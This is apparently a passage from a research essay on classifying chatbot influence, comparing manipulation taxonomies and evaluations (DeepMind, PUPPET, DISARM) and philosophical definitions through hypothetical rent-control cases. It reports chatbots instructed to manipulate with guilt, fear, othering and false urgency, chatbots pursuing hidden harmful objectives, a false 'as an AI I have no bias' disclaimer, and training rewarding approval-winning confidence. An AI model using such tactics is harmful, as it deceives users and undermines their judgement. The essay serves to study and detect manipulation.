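This definition could cover influences that the six mechanisms leave out. For instance, output that exploits the machine heuristic could meet the second condition, although none of the mechanisms mentions that heuristic.

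### Where each influence fits

Human-like cues are the easiest to classify because anthropomorphism is a separate mechanism. A friendly manner also falls under trust and rapport, which includes praise and simulated empathy.

Confidence fits under deception, as "fake expertise/false authority". El-Sayed and colleagues have in mind models that state false or nonsensical things in an authoritative tone. It's less clear where they would put a correct answer that a model states with more certainty than its internal estimate justifies. Such an answer still gives readers the wrong idea of how far to rely on it.

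Fluency is similarly hard to classify. The closest match in this scheme is the ability to write believable answers in any context, which is also listed as a form of deception. GPT-3's polished sentences about plants on the moon fit that description, but a model's correct answers are just as polished. A category for deception leaves out the correct answers that led readers to trust the style.

Apparent omniscience only partly fits current taxonomies of manipulation. A chatbot that bluffs about an obscure housing law is claiming false authority. But if a user trusts it on rents because it answered well on other subjects, an evaluator who checked those earlier answers one at a time would find nothing wrong with them.

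The scheme has no entry for presumed objectivity, either in the summary table or in the appendices that expand on it. El-Sayed and colleagues define trust as a willingness to depend on another party, which could include trust based on presumed objectivity. But every feature they list under "trust and rapport", from politeness to flattery, would make a chatbot seem friendly rather than impartial.

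Lack of transparency is a better match when a chatbot serves a hidden aim, as Burtell and Woodside's chatbot with the paid restaurant recommendation would. But a reader may overestimate how impartial a chatbot is even when there is no hidden aim. The developer then has nothing to disclose except the model's limitations.

Under the scheme, the rent-control paragraph's omissions would count as cherry-picking, a way of altering the choice environment. But cherry-picking, like card stacking on the 1937 list, is the same fault whether a person or an AI wrote the paragraph.

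### Why presumed objectivity is missing

Presumed objectivity doesn't fit well in El-Sayed and colleagues' taxonomy, mainly because it is a belief that users bring with them. The taxonomy lists mechanisms, which it describes as the functions and attributes that let a model persuade. A developer can look for flattery in a model's output and train the model to use less of it, but there is no comparable feature to look for when users already believe that machines don't take sides.

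The scheme allows for differences between users, but treats their predispositions as context. An appendix lists age, mental health, loneliness, knowledge of the subject, the timing of a message and social deprivation, and gives the example of a non-native speaker who may be especially vulnerable to false authority. Most of these factors make some people easier to influence than others, whereas presumed neutrality may be common among users who are not vulnerable in any of these ways.

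Still, a list of model features can cover influences that depend on users' beliefs. Anthropomorphism also happens in the user's mind, and El-Sayed and colleagues include it by listing the features that prompt it. They could do the same for presumed objectivity by listing features such as an impersonal tone or the statement "I have no political opinions". But these features would only partly explain the belief, because some users presume a chatbot is neutral as soon as they learn it is a machine.

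The omission also has practical reasons. El-Sayed and colleagues describe their list as a starting point that is "not comprehensive." They included only mechanisms with clear links to persuasion in existing research, and in 2024 there was limited evidence that presumed neutrality changes opinions. The lead researchers worked in industry and wanted measures that developers could readily adopt. Most experiments since then have found that an AI label adds little persuasive force, which makes the gap less serious.

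The gap matters for some of the remedies they propose, such as instructing a model to use an academic style or play a "neutral and objective news reporter". If this makes the model select evidence more fairly, readers have good reason to trust it more. But if the model only changes its tone, it may present the same one-sided evidence in a form readers are less likely to question.

El-Sayed and colleagues also recommend making it as clear as possible that an AI is not human. This should reduce the harm from human-like cues, but a developer who checked for side effects using only the six mechanisms would have no reason to look at whether people had become more likely to presume the AI is neutral.

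### PUPPET and the DISARM interface

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) introduces PUPPET, a taxonomy that puts more emphasis on motives. It identifies manipulation by how hidden the influence is, whether it exploits people's vulnerabilities, and how closely it targets the individual, though an influence can count as manipulation without all three. The second stage is to decide whether the manipulation is wrong, based on who benefits, how vulnerable the user is, whether the user can reverse the decision, and how much power each side has.

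The taxonomy also lists 17 tactics. Eight, such as guilt, flattery and moral outrage, work on emotions, and four, including scarcity and making one option the default, work on attention. The other five use social norms, and several of these, such as "bandwagon", resemble techniques the Institute for Propaganda Analysis described.

None of the 17 tactics covers presumed neutrality. "Authority" comes closest to apparent omniscience, but a chatbot uses this tactic only when it invokes experts or institutions, for example by claiming that Harvard researchers favour some approach. A reader treating the chatbot itself as the authority does not count. Hiddenness is closer to presumed neutrality, because it covers a chatbot that seems to be helping while pursuing an undisclosed goal. But like lack of transparency in the DeepMind scheme, it applies only if there is a goal to hide.

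Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, turned PUPPET into a warning system for people using a chatbot. In the prototype, a label under a message shows whether the message applies emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users can open the label to see which words the system flagged, which of the 17 tactics they represent and what hidden incentive they might serve. After 12 people tried the prototype, the researchers kept the labels but removed a detailed side panel that few people had used.

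They then tested the revised interface with 488 people who asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. People who saw the disclosures moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than people who didn't. They also thought its advice was more biased and rated the chatbot as less ethical, reliable and well-intentioned.

DISARM has no label for presumed neutrality but may still weaken it, because its disclosures reveal that the chatbot has a hidden incentive. This gives people a reason to distrust everything the chatbot writes, including messages that use none of the tactics. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure told people a chatbot's aim and instructions, without flagging tactics in individual messages, and removed about half of the chatbot's influence. The DISARM experiment compared the whole interface with no interface, so it can't show how much of the 78% came from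 flagging tactics and how much from revealing the incentive. Researchers could find out by showing some people only the tactics and others only the incentive.

Every participant talked with a chatbot that had a harmful objective, so the experiment also doesn't show how DISARM would affect an honest chatbot's influence. It doesn't show how people would treat an unlabelled message either. The rent-control paragraph uses none of PUPPET's 17 tactics, except perhaps one-sided framing. If DISARM left it unlabelled, a reader might conclude that the system had checked the paragraph and found it fair, much as warnings on some news items can make items without warnings seem more credible.

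### DeepMind's 2026 evaluation

Google DeepMind used its 2024 scheme to test a model on people. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, report nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement with the model, which the researchers had covertly instructed to argue for one side. In one version they also told it to use manipulative tactics, and in the other they told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

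The researchers measured the model's "propensity", meaning how often it used manipulative cues, separately from its "efficacy", meaning how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour. These correspond roughly to process harm and outcome harm. To measure propensity, they had another language model look for eight cues in the conversations about public policy:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
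- othering and maligning (turning people against a group)
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

All eight cues are things a model does in a message. The list leaves out presumed neutrality. It also leaves out human-like cues and false authority, both of which are in the 2024 scheme. Akbulut and colleagues chose the eight cues after experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics judged them the most important for tracking threats to people's ability to deliberate.

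When the researchers told the model to manipulate, 30.3% of its responses contained at least one cue, compared with 8.8% otherwise. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs about policy, and both changed them more often than the cards did. In the other two domains, telling the model to manipulate made some belief changes more common, so the tactics may matter more for some subjects than others.

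The direction of the association also varied by cue. People were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it made them doubt their surroundings or maligned a group. The researchers didn't assign cues to conversations at random, so the model may have used fear or guilt when people were already resisting. They also didn't correct for making many comparisons, so some of these associations could be due to chance.

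The evaluation includes some evidence about what participants believed, because they afterwards rated the model on qualities such as objectivity and knowledgeability. Of the three domains, they rated it least knowledgeable in health, where it was also least effective. This is consistent with the idea that seeming knowledgeable helps a chatbot persuade, but it is weak evidence. The health conversations were also more repetitive, and people may rate a chatbot as less knowledgeable because it failed to convince them.

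The table compares all four schemes. "Partly" means that a scheme covers some cases of the influence under another name.

| Influence | DeepMind scheme (2024) | PUPPET | DISARM | DeepMind evaluation (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presumed neutrality | No entry, though hidden motives count as lack of transparency | No tactic, though hidden motives count as hiddenness | No tactic, but discloses hidden incentives | Not a cue, but a survey asks about objectivity |
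| Human-like cues | Own mechanism | Partly, as flattery | Partly, as flattery | Not a cue |
| Fluency | Partly, as believable answers | No entry | No entry | Not a cue |
| Confidence | Partly, as false authority | No entry | No entry | Not a cue |
| Apparent omniscience | Partly, as false authority | Only if the chatbot invokes experts or institutions | Only if the chatbot invokes experts or institutions | Not a cue, but a survey asks about knowledgeability |

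### Can a rater detect these influences in a transcript?

Suppose two people have word-for-word the same conversation with a chatbot about rent control. One thinks the chatbot is impartial and changes her mind. The other has heard that a landlords' association runs it and does not change his. A rater who sees only the transcripts has no basis for scoring the two conversations differently. Label experiments, which vary what people are told about a message's source, create this situation on purpose.

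People who believe different things about a chatbot usually write different replies, so a rater who reads both sides of a conversation can pick up hints of what the user believes. For example, participants whom DiGiuseppe and Robison had warned about political bias argued back more, and a user might even write "you've got no reason to lie to me". But a reply like "OK, thanks" may come from someone who trusts the chatbot or from someone who has checked the argument and found it sound.

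El-Sayed and colleagues warn that people who rate a model's answers may not notice manipulative behaviour that works on them unconsciously, and may even rate it favourably. A rater who shares the user's assumption that machines are objective may see nothing to flag in an answer that sounds objective.

Even tactics that appear in the text are hard to agree on. In a study by Shen and colleagues, two trained annotators labelled the tactics in 98 chatbot messages and chose the same label only 55.1% of the time. They agreed much better on whether a chatbot was pursuing a hidden incentive, but they rated only 17 conversations for this.

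Shen and colleagues also tested whether automated detectors could measure how much people's beliefs had changed. They had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o for everyday advice and rate a related belief before and after. They scored every conversation using instructions from earlier research on detecting manipulation and persuasion. A general persuasiveness rating correlated weakly with the size of the change (0.137), and the other eight scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04.

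These results don't show that users' beliefs about the chatbot explain what the detectors missed. Most of the detectors tested for deception or manipulation, and people may have responded to ordinary evidence instead. The main measure also didn't account for the direction of the change, so a person who turned against the chatbot's position counted the same as one who moved towards it.

Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict each person's final rating from the conversation and the initial rating. Correlations between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. Some of that success may come from the initial rating alone, because someone who starts at 95 out of 100 has far more room to move down than up.

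The researchers then gave the models a profile of each participant, including how much the person trusted AI. This clearly improved the predictions of only one of the four models. That is some evidence that trust in AI doesn't strongly affect persuasion, since otherwise the profiles might have helped more. But trust was one item in a long profile, and the models may not have been able to use it. We also can't tell from a person's general trust in AI whether they thought this particular chatbot was neutral.

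Definitions that depend on how people think are also hard for raters to apply. Kong (2025), in *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI*, planned to have researchers label about 2,000 Reddit comments as rational persuasion or manipulation. Kong assumes that manipulation relies on fast, heuristic thinking, and rational persuasion on slow, deliberate thinking. But one reader may think carefully about a comment that another only glances at, so a label can only record how the rater expects a typical reader to respond. That could still be useful if the rater has good evidence about typical readers, including what they believe about machines.

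Measuring changes in belief avoids some of these problems. Akbulut and colleagues call manipulation "dyadic" because an attempt succeeds only if a person changes their view. If presumed neutrality helped Gemini persuade people, their measure of efficacy already includes that effect. But their measure can't isolate it, because Gemini differed from the cards in many ways, including letting people ask questions. The cards also had apparent sources. The researchers suggest that the health cards may have worked unusually well because they seemed to contain reviews from a focus group, while the finance cards seemed to come from analysts.

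This affects how companies should interpret their safety tests. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes a new "critical capability level" at Google DeepMind, meant to identify models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in severely harmful ways. A test for such a level treats persuasive power as a property of the model, but if part of that power comes from what people believe about chatbots, it can change after the test. A model that was moderately persuasive before release could become more so, without being altered, if the public came to see chatbots as more impartial.

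## When is such influence manipulation, and where should it be classified?

A reader who believes the rent-control paragraph because she thinks chatbots take no side may be a victim of manipulation, or she may simply trust chatbots too much. Which it is depends partly on what other people did. Philosophers have proposed several tests for manipulation, and they give different answers in cases like these:

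- An *over-trusted chatbot* answers questions about rents truthfully and has no hidden aim. Its users think it is more accurate and impartial than it is, and the developer hasn't noticed.
- A *silent developer* runs the same chatbot but has learned from its own surveys that users trust the answers too much. It changes nothing.
- A *false disclaimer* comes from a chatbot that writes "as an AI I have no bias" while following instructions to turn people against rent control.
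- A *borrowed voice* is what the landlords' campaigner uses when he prompts a chatbot again and again until it writes the paragraph he wants, then posts the result as the AI's view of rent control.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Persuasion and coercion are usually open, since people know when someone is arguing with or threatening them.

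Susser and colleagues argue that a nutrition label is not manipulative, because shoppers can see it and it helps them think, but that a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level plausibly is, because it relies on diners not noticing the placement. They accept that a large enough benefit can justify manipulation, but they think it always does some harm. For example, a man whom someone secretly steers into exercising gets fitter without understanding why he changed.

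The false disclaimer meets every part of this definition, since the people who wrote the instructions intend to change users' minds, conceal that intention and exploit the machine heuristic. The campaigner with the borrowed voice also qualifies, because he hides how many attempts his paragraph took.

The over-trusted chatbot doesn't qualify, because nobody intends to exploit anyone. Its influence may still be hidden, though. Susser and colleagues point out that people stop noticing a technology once they are used to it, so a daily user may never ask why she finds the chatbot credible.

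The silent developer is harder to judge, because knowing about a weakness is different from intending to exploit it. A developer that keeps quiet because trusting users renew their subscriptions is using their mistake to keep them paying, which comes close to manipulation. It is negligent if it simply has not yet addressed the problem.

The definition also depends on what has to be hidden. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, lists three possibilities: the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism and how someone produced the influence. If hiding how it was produced were enough, any unlabeled persuasive text from an AI would be manipulative, however fair it was. If hiding the mechanism were enough, much honest persuasion by chatbots might also count, since few users know exactly why they believe what they read. Requiring the intended outcome to be hidden identifies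 the false disclaimer more precisely, but the campaigner might then not count as manipulative if everyone knows which side he is on.

### Can manipulation be open?

Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In an example he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father tells his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes to New York. She cancels the trip out of guilt, although his tactic is obvious. In another example, Zaire, a marketing expert, sees more and more adverts for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She knows how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

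Chatbots could influence people in the same way. A reader may know that companies train chatbots and that a chatbot's answers can be slanted, and still find the even tone of the rent-control paragraph reassuring.

Klenk also objects in principle to requiring that manipulation be hidden. Under that requirement, a car salesman who plays on buyers' pride manipulates the buyers who don't notice but not those who do, although he does the same thing to both. Klenk thinks that whether the salesman manipulates them should depend on what he does. Otherwise victims seem partly to blame for failing to notice, and governments may prefer educating the public to restraining the manipulators. The same concern applies to warnings about AI, which can make the false disclaimer less effective but don't improve the conduct of the people responsible for the disclaimer.

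Defenders of the hidden-influence view could reply that trying to hide the influence is enough for manipulation. Klenk says that Susser and colleagues reject this option, but their text is less clear. They call attempted covertness central to manipulation, but also say that a manipulator strictly succeeds only if the target remains unaware. On that reading, the salesman tries to manipulate both buyers and succeeds with one. This reply explains the salesman case, but not the cases of Zaire and the guilty daughter, because the influence on them is not hidden.

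Under Klenk's own test, someone acts manipulatively if he aims to make another person do, think or feel something by a certain method, and doesn't care whether the method reveals any reasons that person has for doing so. Klenk first called this attitude "carelessness", but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he now prefers "indifference", because "careless" made people think of lazy manipulators rather than clever, scheming ones.

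The false disclaimer and the borrowed voice both fail this test. The campaigner chose the chatbot for its reputation, and he would have used it whether or not the paragraph gave readers a good reason to oppose rent control. The therapy director who hung her staff's diplomas on the wall passes, because the diplomas gave patients a real reason to follow the advice.

The silent developer may be manipulating users about the chatbot but not about housing. If it has no view on rent control, it isn't trying to make anyone believe anything about rents, so the first part of the test doesn't apply. But it wants people to keep using its product. If it relies on an undeserved appearance of impartiality to keep them, and doesn't care whether that appearance gives them a reason to stay, it is manipulating them about the chatbot.

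Even the over-trusted chatbot may be somewhat manipulative. If it sounds authoritative because training rewarded answers that people rated highly, the tone is there to win approval, whether or not it helps anyone see the reasons. The tone is then no accident, even though nobody planned it. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a blog post that mentions generative AI, examines non-accidental influence whether or not anyone intended it.

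Klenk's test is broad enough to cover parents who get small children to do things without explaining why, which he suspects is often permissible. Anyone who uses his definition therefore needs a separate argument to show that a particular case is wrong.

### Inducing a mistake

In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, the philosopher Robert Noggle argues that all ordinary manipulation, from flattery to gaslighting, induces a mistake in the target's mind. The mistake need not be a false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of inducing an emotion that makes an option seem more appropriate than it is.

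With a chatbot, the mistake could be giving an argument more weight than its source deserves. The reader could then be manipulated even if every sentence in the rent-control paragraph were true. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which someone keeps a traveller off a plane by telling him about real recent crashes. The campaigner's claim that an AI wrote his paragraph is also true but misleading.

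*Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) classes Noggle's account as influencer-centred and stresses that it requires an agent who intentionally influences the other person's attitudes. In the borrowed voice case, if the campaigner had asked one neutral question and shared the answer because he sincerely thought chatbots were impartial, he would have passed on his own mistake without intending to mislead anyone. But he kept prompting until he got the answer he wanted, so he knew the answer wasn't impartial.

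The false disclaimer is also manipulation by this test, but the over-trusted chatbot isn't, because nobody set out to induce its users' mistake.

It is debatable whether the silent developer induces a mistake by leaving it uncorrected. The developer resembles a shopkeeper who sees a customer mistake a copy for an antique and takes the money. Many people would call the shopkeeper dishonest, but "manipulative" seems a stretch unless he also keeps the lights low to make the copy harder to spot. A developer would be doing the equivalent if it removed expressions of doubt from the chatbot's answers because they made users less trusting.

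### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

These tests work best when there is a person who can be accused of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues focus mainly on AI systems that learn to manipulate without their designers intending it. They describe four dimensions along which definitions of manipulation differ, and the difficulties of each, but don't settle on one definition.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. Carroll and colleagues suggest that such an incentive may explain chatbots' authoritative tone, and the over-trusted chatbot may have had the same incentive. But a system doesn't always learn the behavior its training would reward, and it can pick up manipulative habits by imitating human writing.

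An AI system has *intent* if it makes sense to describe it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition would distinguish a chatbot that works out how to win a user's trust from one that is trusted by chance, but researchers have no agreed way to measure intent. Carroll and colleagues add that a system's intent, or lack of it, doesn't reduce its designers' responsibility. The silent developer therefore can't excuse itself by showing that its model wasn't planning anything.

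*Covertness* is how unaware people are of the way a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. In their view, someone who knows about the influence and accepts it is being persuaded, and someone who knows about it and doesn't accept it is being coerced. But Zaire, who doesn't accept the adverts' influence, is free to ignore them and so doesn't seem to be coerced.

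*Harm* is hard to judge because it requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened otherwise. A user who trusts the chatbot too much may still end up better informed than if she had read a campaign leaflet. The false disclaimer may move someone towards the view that most economists hold. Carroll and colleagues warn that deciding which changes of belief are harmful involves contested values. Susser and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by locating the harm in how the person reached her decision, whatever she decided.

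The table applies the other three tests to the cases. None of these philosophers discusses the cases, so the verdicts are inferred from the definitions.

| Case | Hidden exploitation (Susser and colleagues) | Induced mistake (Noggle) | Indifference to reasons (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-trusted chatbot | No | No | Only if training favoured approval over reasons |
| Silent developer | Only if it deliberately profits from the mistake | Disputable | Possibly, about the product but not about rents |
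| False disclaimer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Borrowed voice | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The definitions agree about cases where somebody misleads people on purpose, but they disagree about cases where the developer does nothing, which may be more common.

### When is it reasonable to defer to a machine?

People often defer to calculators and satellite navigation, and nobody calls that manipulation. If, for example, a chatbot were right about housing 90% of the time and a reader couldn't check its answers, it would be reasonable for her to be 90% confident in them. On this view, a machine's credibility is a problem only when people trust it more than its reliability warrants, as they would if they were 99% confident in those answers.

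This is a good objection to treating all deference to chatbots as suspect. But reliability has to include fair selection of evidence as well as accuracy, and a reader who defers to a chatbot needs grounds for expecting both.

A person can also have the right level of trust by luck. Someone who is 90% confident in everything any chatbot writes has the right level of trust in one that is right 90% of the time, but she would be just as confident in one that was right half the time. Her deference is warranted only if it would fall when the chatbot's reliability fell, or if she relies on someone who checks.

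Well-judged trust does not rule out manipulation either. Suppose a chatbot answers 95 questions out of 100 correctly and gives false answers to the other five because a sponsor has paid for them. A user who is 95% confident in each answer has judged its overall accuracy correctly, yet the operator exploits her trust five times. El-Sayed and colleagues make the related point that trust makes people more receptive to both good arguments and manipulation. The over-trusted chatbot is the reverse case, because its users trust it too much but nobody is manipulating them.

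Trust can also be too low. By Noggle's test, a politician's knowingly false accusation of bias against an accurate chatbot is manipulative, as is the false disclaimer.

### Four places to put it

Klenk compares definitions of manipulation to searchlights, which reveal some things and leave others in the dark. He distinguishes two standards for choosing between them. On the narrow standard, a good definition covers all cases of manipulation and nothing else. On the broad standard, the effects of using the definition also matter. The same choice applies to categories in a taxonomy, because a category that satisfies a philosopher may be useless to someone rating transcripts.

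The simplest option is to classify the influence under authority, on the view that people defer to the chatbot as they do to experts. Raters already understand this category, and using it would let researchers compare chatbots directly with doctors and professors. The experiments in which an AI label did about as well as an expert label, but no better, give little reason to create a new category. This classification seems right when the influence comes from the chatbot's apparent omniscience.

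Classifying presumed neutrality as a form of authority works badly, because authority is mainly about expertise and presumed neutrality is about motive. A reader may think that a chatbot knows less about housing than an economist but trust it more because they think it has no political allegiance. The remedies also differ, since checking whether the chatbot is competent won't reveal that someone has instructed it to take a side.

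A separate category for machine-specific influence would make that harder to overlook. Evaluators would have to ask whether users thought the chatbot was neutral, as they already ask whether it flattered users. El-Sayed and colleagues set a precedent by giving anthropomorphism its own category. Another reason for a separate category is that no human speaker can honestly benefit from being thought incapable of wanting anything.

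But only that belief is strictly specific to machines. A category defined by the kind of speaker would group influences that work in different ways and separate most of them from their human counterparts. It could also be close to useless in practice, because if every answer from a known chatbot benefits a little from the machine heuristic, raters would apply the category to every answer. Limiting the category to large effects would require evidence of such effects, which most experiments with labels haven't found.

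A third option is to classify the influence as a condition that strengthens other techniques. El-Sayed and colleagues make a similar argument about personalisation, which they think does little harm alone but can make manipulation more effective. This option fits the experiments in which a chatbot lost part of its influence when people had reason to doubt its neutrality, and most of its influence when it couldn't use facts.

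However, trust can persuade people without strengthening another technique, since a chatbot's verdict alone was enough to change some students' answers. Classifying presumed neutrality as a background condition also leaves out acts that encourage the presumption, such as a chatbot writing that it has no bias.

The remaining option is to call the problem over-reliance and leave it out of the taxonomy. This works very well for the over-trusted chatbot, since its users need a better idea of when it is wrong. It also reserves the term "manipulation" for conduct that is actually manipulative. Klenk notes that one earlier definition of manipulation by AI was so inclusive that its own authors thought it might be "too wide-ranging", and a taxonomy that classified every trusted chatbot as manipulative would have the same problem.

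Over-reliance is limited as a classification because it describes only the user's side. The people behind the false disclaimer and the borrowed voice depend on over-reliance as a pickpocket depends on inattention. If the record contains only the user's error, the natural response is to train users, which is the outcome Klenk objects to in the hidden-influence view.

### A two-part record

Each option handles some cases well, which suggests that they may answer different questions. Authority and presumed neutrality are reasons people believe a speaker, while card stacking is something a speaker does. A single list forces a choice between them. El-Sayed and colleagues faced this problem when they found that one feature could contribute to several mechanisms, and for simplicity they listed each feature only under the mechanism it fitted best.

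A taxonomy could instead have one field for the technique in the message and another for the source of the speaker's credibility. Attached to the second field would be a note on how the developer, or whoever else was responsible, had dealt with the user's belief:

- *Created* means that they led users to a belief they would not otherwise have had, for example through advertising or design.
- *Claimed* means that they stated the belief to be true, or had the chatbot state it.
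- *Left uncorrected* means that they did neither. The note should add whether they knew about the belief.

No organisation uses this record as a standard. It is one option that the arguments above support, and it would look like this for the four cases:

| Case | Technique in the message | Source of credibility | How the belief was handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-trusted chatbot | None | Presumed neutrality, apparent omniscience | Developer left it uncorrected, unknowingly |
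| Silent developer | None | Presumed neutrality, apparent omniscience | Developer left it uncorrected, knowingly |
| False disclaimer | Misrepresentation, plus any others it uses | Presumed neutrality | Operator claimed it through the chatbot |
| Borrowed voice | Card stacking | Presumed neutrality | Campaigner claimed it; developer left it uncorrected |

The first two rows have the same messages and users, and differ only in what the developer knew. In the third row, the sentence "as an AI I have no bias" is a technique because it is in the text, while the user's belief goes in the second field. The user may have held that belief before reading the sentence, so the two need separate evidence. The fourth row shows why the note has to name someone, since the campaigner and the developer did different things.

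The record doesn't specify which rows are manipulation, so people who disagree about whether manipulation must be hidden could use the same rows and draw different conclusions.

The record has no field for the speaker's goal, and it may need one. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment by Sahand Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with a hidden objective steered people towards harmful choices. A covert incentive alone was nearly as effective as explicit psychological strategies, so a rater who recorded only the strategies would have missed much of what mattered.

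### What the record would cost

More fields give raters more to disagree about. Suppose raters agreed on the technique 55% of the time, as PUPPET's annotators did, on the source of credibility 70% of the time and on the handling of the belief 80% of the time, and that these agreements were independent. (The last two figures are invented.) They would then agree on a whole entry less than a third of the time:

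> 0.55 × 0.70 × 0.80 ≈ 0.31

Disagreements would probably cluster in the same difficult conversations, which would make the true figure higher. Researchers could also report agreement separately for each field, so a poor result for one wouldn't count against the others.

The number of possible entries grows quickly too. With PUPPET's 17 tactics or none, five sources of credibility or none, and three ways of handling each belief, there are 288 combinations, even if each conversation gets only one tactic and one source:

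> 18 × (5 × 3 + 1) = 288

Separate fields are better than a longer list because raters would need to learn only 25 labels to produce the combinations. But most of these combinations would be too rare to study.

A more serious difficulty is that two of the three entries depend on information outside the transcript. To fill in the source of credibility, researchers would have to ask users what they believed or vary those beliefs in an experiment. But Carroll and colleagues warn that people may say a system influenced them simply because someone suggested it. To find out how a developer handled a belief, an auditor would need the developer's advertising, instructions to the model and research on users, which the company may not share.

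Raters would often have to write "unknown", and more often for the silent developer than for the one with the false disclaimer, because only the disclaimer leaves a public record. This could even favour ignorance, since a developer that never studied how far people trusted its chatbot could truthfully say that it didn't know. Carroll and colleagues mention Marcia Baron's view that a manipulator need only pursue an aim and be reckless about the means, which may help here. An auditor who accepted this view could add "should have known" as an entry, but that would give raters another judgement to disagree about.

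A less laborious version would have raters label only the techniques in each transcript, as they do now. Researchers would measure the sources of credibility once for each product, by surveying its users and varying what they were told about it, and auditors would review the developer's conduct for each product. This would miss differences between individual users. It would also miss the campaigner, who uses the product in a way its developer didn't test, so someone would have to examine his posts separately.
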